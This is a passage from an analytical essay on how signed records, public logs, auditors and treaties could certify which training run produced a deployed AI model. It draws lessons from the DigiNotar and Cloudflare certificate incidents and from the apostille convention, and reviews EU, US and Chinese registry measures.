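| exact_manifest | The later stage read the manifest that the earlier one wrote |
| path_match | Two separate records give the same file location |
| inferred_from_log | Reserved for future use with evidence from log files |
| missing | There isn't enough information to establish a link |

These labels are a good idea that other registers could copy, since an apostille looks the same whether the official compared the signature carefully or glanced at it. But the labels only show how the team recorded a link, not whether the link is correct. For example, the software treats a fine-tuning run as the child of an earlier run if the fine-tuning run loaded its starting weights from the location where the earlier run saved them. If somebody replaced the file in between, the locations would still match and the recorded parent would be wrong. Comparing hashes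 would expose the replacement, but the registry appendix doesn't mention hashes or signatures.

The team can also register old runs using saved settings and checkpoint folders. This is sensible for a laboratory that wants to compare new results with old ones, but outsiders can't conclude from an entry's existence that the team made it at the time of the run.

The report says the system enforces a "verifiable chain from training data to scores". That is fair for the team, whose members can open the files and check. An outsider would have to trust that nobody had edited the manifests, and the people who can edit them are the people whose work they describe. Comparing a manifest's two copies would reveal a careless change to one, but not a deliberate change to both. These limits are acceptable in a tool built for tracing experiments, but they would be a failing if a regulator accepted the same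 files as proof of how a model was trained.

### What public logs did for web certificates

Web browsers faced a related problem earlier. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser has to verify that it has reached the real bank. The site presents a certificate that links its name to a public key and is signed by a company called a certificate authority. The authority is separate from the bank and should check who controls the name. In principle, this provides the independent certifier that a self-issued run record lacks.

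DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, began in 1998 as a private collaboration of notaries. In Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, the security company Fox-IT reconstructed how an intruder took over its systems in the summer of 2011:

- 17 June: The intruder broke into the outer part of the network.
- 1 July: The intruder reached the secure section, which held the servers that issued certificates.
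- 10 July: The intruder issued the first false certificate.
- 19 July: DigiNotar detected the break-in. It revoked the false certificates it knew about and by the end of the month believed that it had contained the problem.
- 28 August: Somebody publicly posted the contents of a false certificate for Google's sites, which DigiNotar had not revoked.

By then attackers had used the Google certificate for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran. According to *Operation Black Tulip*, by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, DigiNotar didn't immediately report the attack to its customers or the authorities, and the affair led to its bankruptcy.

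DigiNotar was an independent certifier, but it had the weakness of a self-kept register because it kept its own record of what it issued, mostly on the same servers that the intruder controlled. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that somebody had tampered with the logs, so a lack of suspicious entries proved nothing. They identified 531 false certificates but warned that the list wasn't complete. Several servers also held serial numbers that didn't match DigiNotar's official records, which suggested that there might be more false certificates.

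The attack led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs run by several organisations. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that at least two logs have received it. The logs don't stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate, but site owners can search them for certificates they never requested.

The owner of a name or address still has to check for certificates it didn't authorise. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains how the internet company missed twelve such certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of its public service for looking up website names. A Croatian certificate authority, Fina, issued the first in February 2024 and the last in August 2025. Cloudflare runs its own certificate logs and sells a service that warns customers about bad certificates, but its monitoring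 didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses, produced too many alerts to review, and wasn't switched on for all of its own names.

Other people noticed the certificates in early September 2025. Cloudflare's staff misjudged two private reports before they noticed a message on a public mailing list. By then Fina had revoked nine of the twelve certificates, five of them within about half an hour of issuing them, without Cloudflare's knowledge. Once people were looking, they soon found more. In the public discussion *Incident Report* (2025), Andrew Ayer passed on a report of another certificate, presumably also issued in error, for the address 2.2.2.2.

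Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky, because most programs that use its service don't require proof of logging. Fina said that it had issued the certificates for internal testing and destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare couldn't verify that the keys were destroyed. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, but couldn't rule it out.

A register of training runs could detect much less than these logs do. Google knows which certificates it has ordered, so it can recognise a false one immediately. Normally, only the developer who wrote a record about R knows for certain whether it is true. A data supplier might notice that its books were missing from the list, or a former employee might remember a run differently. Most readers could easily look up the entry but would have nothing to compare it with.

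### Which properties survive

A signed run record can have eight properties that relying parties might care about. Some depend only on the signature, some also need a public log, and the rest depend on facts that the developer's own signatures alone cannot establish.

Integrity is the most secure guarantee, because a matching hash identifies the signed file even if the developer lied about everything else. Attribution (who made the statement) also remains, as long as the auditor got the key from a reliable source and nobody else has used it.

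The developer can still establish the signer's capacity in a limited form, by announcing in advance that its head of training may sign run records on the company's behalf. The regulator can then hold the company to those records, as long as the head of training didn't control the channel used for the announcement. The announcement gives the signer authority to speak for the company, but it doesn't make the record a public document or the signer an independent official.

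A developer that signs a record alone can put any date it likes on it, so the date needs to be backed by an entry in a log that others monitor. The entry shows that the record existed by a certain day. It doesn't show when the training run took place, or that it took place at all.

A log can also help to show that the developer gives everyone the same account, because registered accounts are in public view and someone can find a contradiction between them. Birkholz (2023) goes too far in *SCITT Architecture* by saying that proof of registration ensures that an issuer tells everyone the same thing. A developer could register one account of R for the regulator and another for the hospital, and each would have valid proof.

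The remaining three properties (true lineage, completeness of the register and identity of the service) need evidence from outside the developer. A log can show that nobody has removed an entry, but it can't show that the register is complete, because the developer may not have entered every run. SCITT doesn't aim to fill this gap with a universal or centralised registry. Its charter, published in IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt) Internet Drafts*, excludes one from the group's work.

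| Property | Result | Condition or missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Survives self-issue | An auditor has the file and the genuine public key |
| Attribution | Survives self-issue | The key came from a reliable source, and only the developer can use it |
| Capacity | Survives self-issue, to speak for the company only | The company named its signers in advance through a separate channel |
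| Date | Survives only with a public log | The entry gives the latest date by which the record existed, not the date of the run |
| Same story to all readers | Survives only with a public log | Readers compare the log's roots and look for contradictory entries |
| True lineage | Needs outside evidence | Replay, an independent witness or a proof |
| Complete register | Needs outside evidence | Independent measurements of the developer's computing |
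| Identity of the service | Needs outside evidence | A reference copy or a report from protected hardware |

### Four cases

#### An honest mistake

An engineer attaches R's record to a checkpoint from a sister run, and the developer signs the result in good faith and enters it in a log. As expected from the table, the lineage is wrong even though the file is intact, the signature is genuine, the date is right and every reader sees the same record.

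But the developer might have caught this mistake without help. If the training program had saved the final weights' hash at the end of R, the release team could have compared it with the hash of the file it was about to sign. The outside evidence of lineage required in the table is therefore mainly a safeguard against deception. A good internal registry may be enough to guard against carelessness, which is probably more common, but the regulator can't tell from the outside which developers keep a good one.

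After finding the mistake, the developer should add a correction to the log. The old entry stays, so anyone who saved a copy in June could keep relying on it. The log would have to link the two entries, and the hospital would have to check for corrections, as it would check whether an apostille had been revoked.

#### A record written after the fact

Suppose a publisher sues the developer in September over the books used in R. The developer then writes a record that lists only licensed books and backdates it to March. The developer's signature alone will not expose the false date, but if the court insists on a log entry, that entry will be dated September.

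A late record can still be honest. The Shenzhen institute's registry accepts old runs for good reasons, and a developer might have only recently learned that a regulator wanted the information. The log shows only that the developer wrote the record after it had a motive to leave something out.

The table's conditions for a date and a consistent story are not quite enough, because a developer could prepare several stories in advance. In March, it could log ten commitments for one training run, each hiding a different list of training data. In September, it could reveal whichever list suited its defence, with a genuine March date. The random numbers inside the commitments would prevent outsiders from guessing the other nine lists or seeing that they concerned the same run. To prevent this, each entry also has to name its run openly, and relying parties have to reject any run with more than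 one unexplained entry.

#### An unregistered second run

The developer carries out training run R and records it correctly in the register. It also carries out a second run, S, to train a teacher model that generates much of R's training data, and tells no one about S. Every entry in the register is true, but the regulator's total for the developer's computing is too low because it omits S.

Numbering the runs wouldn't reveal S. Someone might ask about run 42 if the register went from 41 to 43, but the developer can avoid the gap by never giving S a number. Certificate Transparency can deal with unlogged certificates because a false certificate is useless until its owner presents it to a browser, and the browser can require proof of logging. Customers could likewise refuse any deployed checkpoint without an entry in the register, which would force the developer to register R. They couldn't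 do this with S, because the developer never releases its model. A better log wouldn't detect S either, though a power meter or a tap on the cables might detect the extra computation.

#### A stolen key

In July, a thief gets access to the developer's signing system and signs a record for an altered copy of C. The hash and signature both match, so the integrity check technically passes, but the attribution to the developer is false. Keeping the key in special hardware doesn't necessarily prevent this. DigiNotar's private keys were in a hardware module, which staff activated with smartcards. The intruder used active keys through the servers connected to the module. For all but one group of its certificate authorities, DigiNotar had no records of whether or when staff had used those cards.

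The developer knows which records it signed, so, like a website's owner, it could recognise the extra entry in a public log. Cloudflare's experience suggests that even a capable company may take a year and a half to notice if its alerts aren't set up properly.

Theft also gives a dishonest developer an excuse. Suppose the developer signs a false record on 2 June and a break-in follows in July. When the record is found to be false, the developer could blame the thief and escape the liability that was supposed to make its signature trustworthy. The excuse fails if a log shows that the record already existed on 2 June and investigators can date the break-in to July. But if the only dates are those written in the records themselves, the thief could have backdated a forgery to June, and nobody can tell which of them signed the record.

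DigiNotar's customers faced much the same uncertainty. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that the intruder could have made false certificates with the same serial numbers and validity dates as genuine ones. Nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities, and industry standards required DigiNotar to revoke them all, including those it had issued properly.

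## Who could certify from outside the developer

Somebody other than the developer has to supply the evidence for true lineage, a complete register and the identity of the service. To do this for the hospital and the regulator, a certifier must meet three requirements. It must know the signer well enough to tell whether a statement comes from the developer and from someone entitled to make it. It must have no stake in the answer. It must also have access to the evidence, which for training run R means some of the checkpoints, data, network traffic or power readings.

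A Competent Authority usually meets all three, because it only has to compare a signature with its own files. Evidence about R is much harder to get, and most people who could see that evidence work for the developer, sell to it or own part of it.

### Five candidates

Certification by **a state authority** would most closely resemble an apostille. A government can legally require developers to name their signers and can punish them for lying. But the developer's home government may want its AI companies to succeed. The regulator in the hospital's country has less reason to protect the developer, but is farther from the machines.

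The European Union is a useful test of what a state can do. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). A team that size could probably check signatures and hashes for every large developer, but it could not replay parts of many frontier training runs without a lot of borrowed equipment and outside help.

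**An accredited auditor** could work like a notary, signing a statement of what they witnessed. For example, the auditor might write, "On 12 June I loaded the checkpoint from step 30,000, repeated the next 250 steps and got the recorded hash." A careful reader would find this more useful than "This checkpoint came from this training run", because they could work out how much falsely reported training the check would have missed.

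An auditor that the developer chooses and pays may lose the client if it reports a problem. A notary faces the same conflict in theory, but earns very little from one signature, whereas an auditor's contract with a large AI company could be worth millions. A regulator could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a fund to which all developers contribute. The auditors would then need a legal right to see the records, since developers would no longer have a commercial reason to cooperate.

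**The owner of the computers** can see how many processors its customer, the developer, used and for how long, which would help to check the total computation. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the EU's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to estimate that total, one based on the model's parameters and the other on the hardware.

Suppose the developer declares that R trained a model with 200 billion parameters, all of them active, on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total is 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The owner's bills show 600,000 processor-days on chips with a maximum of about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. If the chips averaged 40% of that maximum, they performed about 2.0 × 10²⁵ operations, which fits the declaration well.

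If the bills showed 1.8 million processor-days, the hardware estimate would be about 6.1 × 10²⁵, three times what the developer declared. The difference might come from abandoned branches, inefficient training or the secret run S that trained a teacher model. The regulator couldn't tell which from the bills alone, but would have a reason to ask.

The owner of a data centre is rarely independent of the developer. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. Some developers own their data centres. A developer could also spread its runs over several providers, so that no single provider saw them all.

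**Independent log operators** have the least reason to lie about R, but they see only an account and a hash, so they can't vouch for anything in the record.

**An international body** could reassure countries that distrust each other's regulators. Its access would depend on what its members agreed to. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compare several treaties. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks accounts of nuclear material and inspects sites. The chemical weapons regime routinely inspects declared facilities, but no member has ever used its procedure for challenging another member. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without a verification system. An international body for AI could therefore end up with broad powers to inspect, none at all, or something in between.

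| Candidate | Knows the signer | No stake in the answer | Can see the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| State authority | Yes, if developers must name their signers | Usually, but less so for the home government | Has legal powers, but few staff |
| Accredited auditor | Yes | Only if someone else chooses and pays it | As much as the law or the contract allows |
| Owner of the computers | Yes, as a customer | Rarely | Processor time, power and traffic |
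| Log operators | Only as an account | Usually | Only hashes |
| International body | Through its members or by registration | Yes, unless members interfere | Only what its members agree to |

An auditor that the state appoints and pays comes closest to meeting all three requirements, especially if it can demand the computer owner's bills. Logs would be a cheap addition. But how these certifiers divide the work matters a great deal.

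### Four links or four checkers

Suppose a document passes through four officials, each of whom checks only the previous signature and makes a mistake in 1% of cases. The chance that all four get it right is 0.99⁴, or 96.1%, so at least one makes a mistake in 3.9% of cases. A one-step apostille with an equally careful official fails in only 1% of cases, because it has fewer steps where an error can occur.

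Suppose four people independently check the same fact, such as whether C came from R, and each misses a false claim 1% of the time. If the regulator accepts the claim only when all four approve, a false claim has a 0.01⁴ chance of being accepted, or one in a hundred million.

If each checker also wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, requiring all four to approve will fail 3.9% of honest developers. For most purposes, it would be better for the regulator to accept any claim that at least three of the four approve. Only 0.06% of true claims would then fail, and about four in a million false claims would get through.

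Real checkers are rarely independent. An auditor who replays part of the run and a chip that reports on the training program may depend on the same processor manufacturer. Two auditors may use the same open-source software, with the same bug. If the developer gives every checker the same doctored logs, they may all reach the same wrong conclusion. People also tend to look less carefully at something a colleague has already approved.

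If such a shared cause fools all four checkers once in every thousand false claims, the chance that a false claim gets through is at least one in a thousand, or 100,000 times what the simple calculation gives. A fifth checker would make almost no difference if the same cause fooled that one too. Replacing one of the four with someone who gets different evidence, such as power readings from the electricity supplier, would be much more useful.

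Certifiers can also look independent because each checks something different. An auditor might check the lineage, while the computer owner checks the amount of computation, a log operator checks the date, and a chip checks which model is in use. If each makes a mistake in 1% of cases, at least one part of the certificate will be wrong in 3.9% of cases, as in the chain of four officials. The hospital should therefore count only the certifiers who checked the claim it cares about.

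### Joining, objecting and accepting

The hospital also needs its own country to recognise the certifier. The apostille treaty has a procedure for this. A country that wants to join deposits a document with the Dutch foreign ministry, which notifies the existing parties. Under Article 12, they have six months to object, and the treaty takes effect 60 days after that period ends, about eight months in all. If a country objects, the treaty doesn't apply between it and the newcomer, but the newcomer's relations with the other parties are unaffected.

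The Treaty Database's *Convention abolishing the requirement of legalisation for foreign public documents* records these objections. Most of the countries that objected gave no reason, but some did. Hungary objected to Azerbaijan in December 2004 because of the rule that each country must name its Competent Authorities. Azerbaijan named them, and Hungary withdrew its objection ten weeks later. Austria objected to Kosovo in 2016 because it considered Kosovo's documents insufficiently secure. Several others objected because they didn't recognise Kosovo as a state, a reason unrelated to the quality of its documents.

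Few of the thousands of possible pairs of countries involve an objection, but 26 newcomers have faced at least one. India objected to China in 2023, and twelve countries objected to Bangladesh in 2024 and 2025. Germany maintained its objection to Azerbaijan for 21 years before withdrawing it in March 2026.

A treaty on model certificates could use the same procedure. The European Union might refuse to recognise certificates from a country whose auditors had never carried out a replay, then accept them once the auditors had done so. But disputes over chips and trade would surely affect these decisions too. The United States and China might each reject the other's certificates for reasons unrelated to the auditors' work, which would leave certificates unrecognised where suspicion was greatest.

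The apostille treaty's six-month deadline for objections is also a poor fit for AI. The quality of a registry office changes slowly, but an auditing body could lose its best engineers in a year or fail to keep up with new training methods. After the deadline, an existing party can't raise a valid objection. It can leave the treaty altogether at the end of a five-year period, but the treaty has no procedure for dropping a single partner. Countries that agreed to accept each other's model certificates would need a way to suspend recognition quickly, preferably for one certifier at a time.

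Once the treaty applies between two countries, each has to accept the other's valid apostilles. According to HCCH, an authority can reject an apostille if, for instance, the wrong office issued it, someone forged it or it has come loose from its document. An authority with doubts should first try to resolve them, for example by contacting the issuing office, but it can't require that office to confirm every apostille before accepting it.

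This duty is tolerable because an apostille certifies so little. A similar duty for models could require the regulator to accept only that a named auditor signed a report about C. If the regulator also had to accept the auditor's conclusion, every country would be relying on the least competent auditor in the system, and developers would soon find out which auditor that was.

### An apostille for an auditor's certificate

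Countries may not need a new treaty for the modest version, because the apostille treaty already covers official certificates on private documents. HCCH lets each country's law determine which officials can issue these certificates, so a country could authorize accredited model auditors to issue them.

The developer would sign its statement that C came from R. The auditor would add a certificate describing the replay and its result. The Competent Authority would then issue an ordinary apostille. The law of the country of origin determines whether auditors count as officials, so the hospital's country couldn't reject the apostille just because its own law doesn't treat them as officials.

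The treaty excludes administrative documents that deal directly with commercial or customs operations, and someone might argue that this covers a certificate for a product. That argument would probably fail, because HCCH wants countries to read the exclusion extremely narrowly and some already issue apostilles for health and safety certificates.

The apostille would meet only the first of the three requirements, knowing the signer. The hospital would still have to find out who paid the auditor and what evidence the auditor saw. A careless country could also accredit auditors who approved anything, and its apostilles would be just as valid as any other country's.

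### Three routes for an international inspectorate

An international body would face an odd problem, because an apostille has to come from a state. The treaty doesn't directly address documents from international organisations. HCCH's members approved three solutions in 2018, all of which depend on the country where the organisation is based. Suppose an international inspectorate with its headquarters in Switzerland certifies that C came from R:

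1. The Swiss Competent Authority keeps specimens of the inspectors' signatures and issues an apostille for the certificate directly.
2. A Swiss notary authenticates the certificate or a copy of it, and the Competent Authority issues an apostille for the notary's certificate.
3. Switzerland names a government office to keep the specimens. That office authenticates the inspector's signature, and the Competent Authority issues an apostille for the office's certificate.

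The first route is the best for model certificates, because the authority that issues the apostille also checks the inspector's signature. The second is the easiest to abuse, for the same reason as with forged degrees. The third adds a step, but might suit a country where a science ministry already works closely with the inspectorate.

Countries can't reject such an apostille merely because the document comes from an international organisation. But a country that objected to the host country's accession to the Apostille Convention has no duty under the convention to accept it. India objected to China's accession in 2023, so it would have no such duty if the inspectorate were in China. A treaty on AI models could avoid this by letting the inspectorate publish its own keys and requiring all members to recognise them, so that no host government would need to vouch for its signature.

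### What the European Union requires

No government appears to require anything like these certificates yet. The most detailed duties are in the EU's AI Act. Its Annex XI, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, requires providers to document the computation and time used for training. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk" but, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note, relies on developers' own figures.

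Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model reaches the threshold, or after it learns that the model will. The notice must include the information that demonstrates this. The regulator in the invented case would therefore learn about R fairly early. A provider could try to hide a run by not sending the notice. The Commission can designate a model that the provider failed to report, but it first has to find out that the model exists.

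The details go into the *Model Documentation Form*, part of a code of practice that the European Commission presents as a way for providers to show compliance. The developer of C would have to report the amount of computation, measured or estimated, and describe its own method of measurement. The EU's AI Office can ask for the figure to two significant figures, but national authorities can get only its order of magnitude. A national regulator would see 10²⁵ for a run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and presumably the same figure for a run five times as large.

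The form has an entry called "Model authenticity", which is the nearest thing in current law to an item on an apostille for models. The suggested evidence is "a secure hash if binaries are distributed, or the URL endpoint" for a service, and the developer has to provide it only "where available". The developer of C doesn't distribute its weights, so it could give a web address instead of a hash, and that address would stay the same if the developer replaced C with a smaller model.

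The form also doesn't capture a model's full lineage. Developers have to name parent models only if somebody has already placed them on the market, so they could omit a parent they used internally. An honest developer would have to describe how it generated synthetic data and with which models, which should include the teacher model from run S. But the form has no field for identifying S as a run or linking its records to R's.

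The hospital wouldn't see most of this. The authorities receive their entries only when the AI Office asks for them, and must keep them confidential. Companies that build products on the model get some of the other entries, but the authenticity entry isn't meant for them. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

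This lack of precise identification could cause trouble in an emergency. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission declined to say which model versions were available in the EU. To recall one version of C, officials would need more than a web address to tell it from the next.

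### Voluntary rules in the United States

The United States had a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations under an executive order that it revoked in 2025. Its current measures are voluntary. According to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), an order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government early access to their models for a 30-day review. The government may learn a lot about the copy it receives, but it would need a hash of that copy and evidence from the live service to know that customers later got the same one.

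Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in December to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year. The companies also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

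These auditors could become the best outside witnesses, because they will presumably see records that no other outsider can. But the companies will hire them, and none of the published deadlines concerns a particular checkpoint or training run. For now, the agreement names six companies, which will settle the remaining terms in their contracts with the auditors.

### Official registers and proposals

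Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Commission must protect trade secrets, and the article doesn't require the list to include model hashes. The Act also provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses and may contain another developer's model. China's internet regulator publishes lists of generative AI services that have completed its filing process, with the name of the service or model, the company and a filing number.

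In 2023 Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed a national registry for large AI models in an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues developed the idea in *AI Model Registries* (2024), proposing entries that cover a model's architecture, size, training computation and data. With such a registry, a government would know which large models exist and roughly how their developers made them. An entry would identify C more closely than a product name does, but it wouldn't identify the exact file unless the developer also had to provide a hash.

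| Measure | Binding? | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| EU documentation form | A way to meet binding duties | A checkpoint if the developer gives a hash, otherwise a web address |
| EU list of models with systemic risk | Yes | A named model |
| EU database of high-risk systems | Yes | A product |
| China's lists of generative AI services | Yes | A company and its service or model |
| US early access to models | No | The copy that the government receives |
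| US agreement on outside auditors | No | A company |
| National registries proposed since 2023 | Not yet law | A model, with details of its training |

Sharif and other engineers have designed registers that identify the exact checkpoint, but governments haven't adopted them. These designs leave out who has to sign and what happens if the signer lies. The official registers have legal authority but identify the model only loosely.

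### The case against registers

Some opponents object to the cost. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design would add 2% to 10% to the training budget, and smaller developers would also have to pay lawyers and auditors. Certification could also delay improvements. If it took three weeks and the developer updated C every two weeks, the deployed version would always be newer than the certified one.

Much of this cost is avoidable. A register needs entries only for the checkpoints that reach users and the ones they descend from, not for each of the hundreds that a project like K2-Horizon saves. Hashing a file also takes little compute. The EU could make the authenticity entry compulsory and require a hash for services as well as downloads. That would take each developer a few minutes per release and give the AI Office a fixed file to name in a recall. Checking that C came from R and that the service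 still uses C is the expensive part, so a government could reserve those checks for the most powerful models.

Secrecy is a harder problem. Even if every detail of R appears only as a hash, competitors could learn how many runs the developer carries out, when it finishes them and which models share a parent. Giving an auditor a copy of the weights creates another place to steal them from. A government can keep the register confidential, as the EU does with its form, but then journalists, former employees and data suppliers can't compare the entries with what they know. A reasonable compromise might be to publish the hashes, the dates and the certifiers' names, and show the details only to regulators.

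The objection about false assurance is the most serious, because a register can mislead people even when every entry is true. A sales brochure might describe C as "registered with the European Commission". The hospital's managers could easily think the Commission had tested the model, just as some employers seem to think an apostille is an approval of a degree. Stronger cryptography wouldn't help, and might make the mistake more likely by making the certificate look more impressive.

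Supporters of registers can rightly point out that buyers already trust product names, which give them less information, but few people think a product name comes from the government. The best remedy is probably to require each certifier to state in one plain sentence what it checked. "We confirmed that the developer's release manager signed this statement" would reassure the hospital's managers much less than an official seal, but it would give them a better idea of what they still had to find out.
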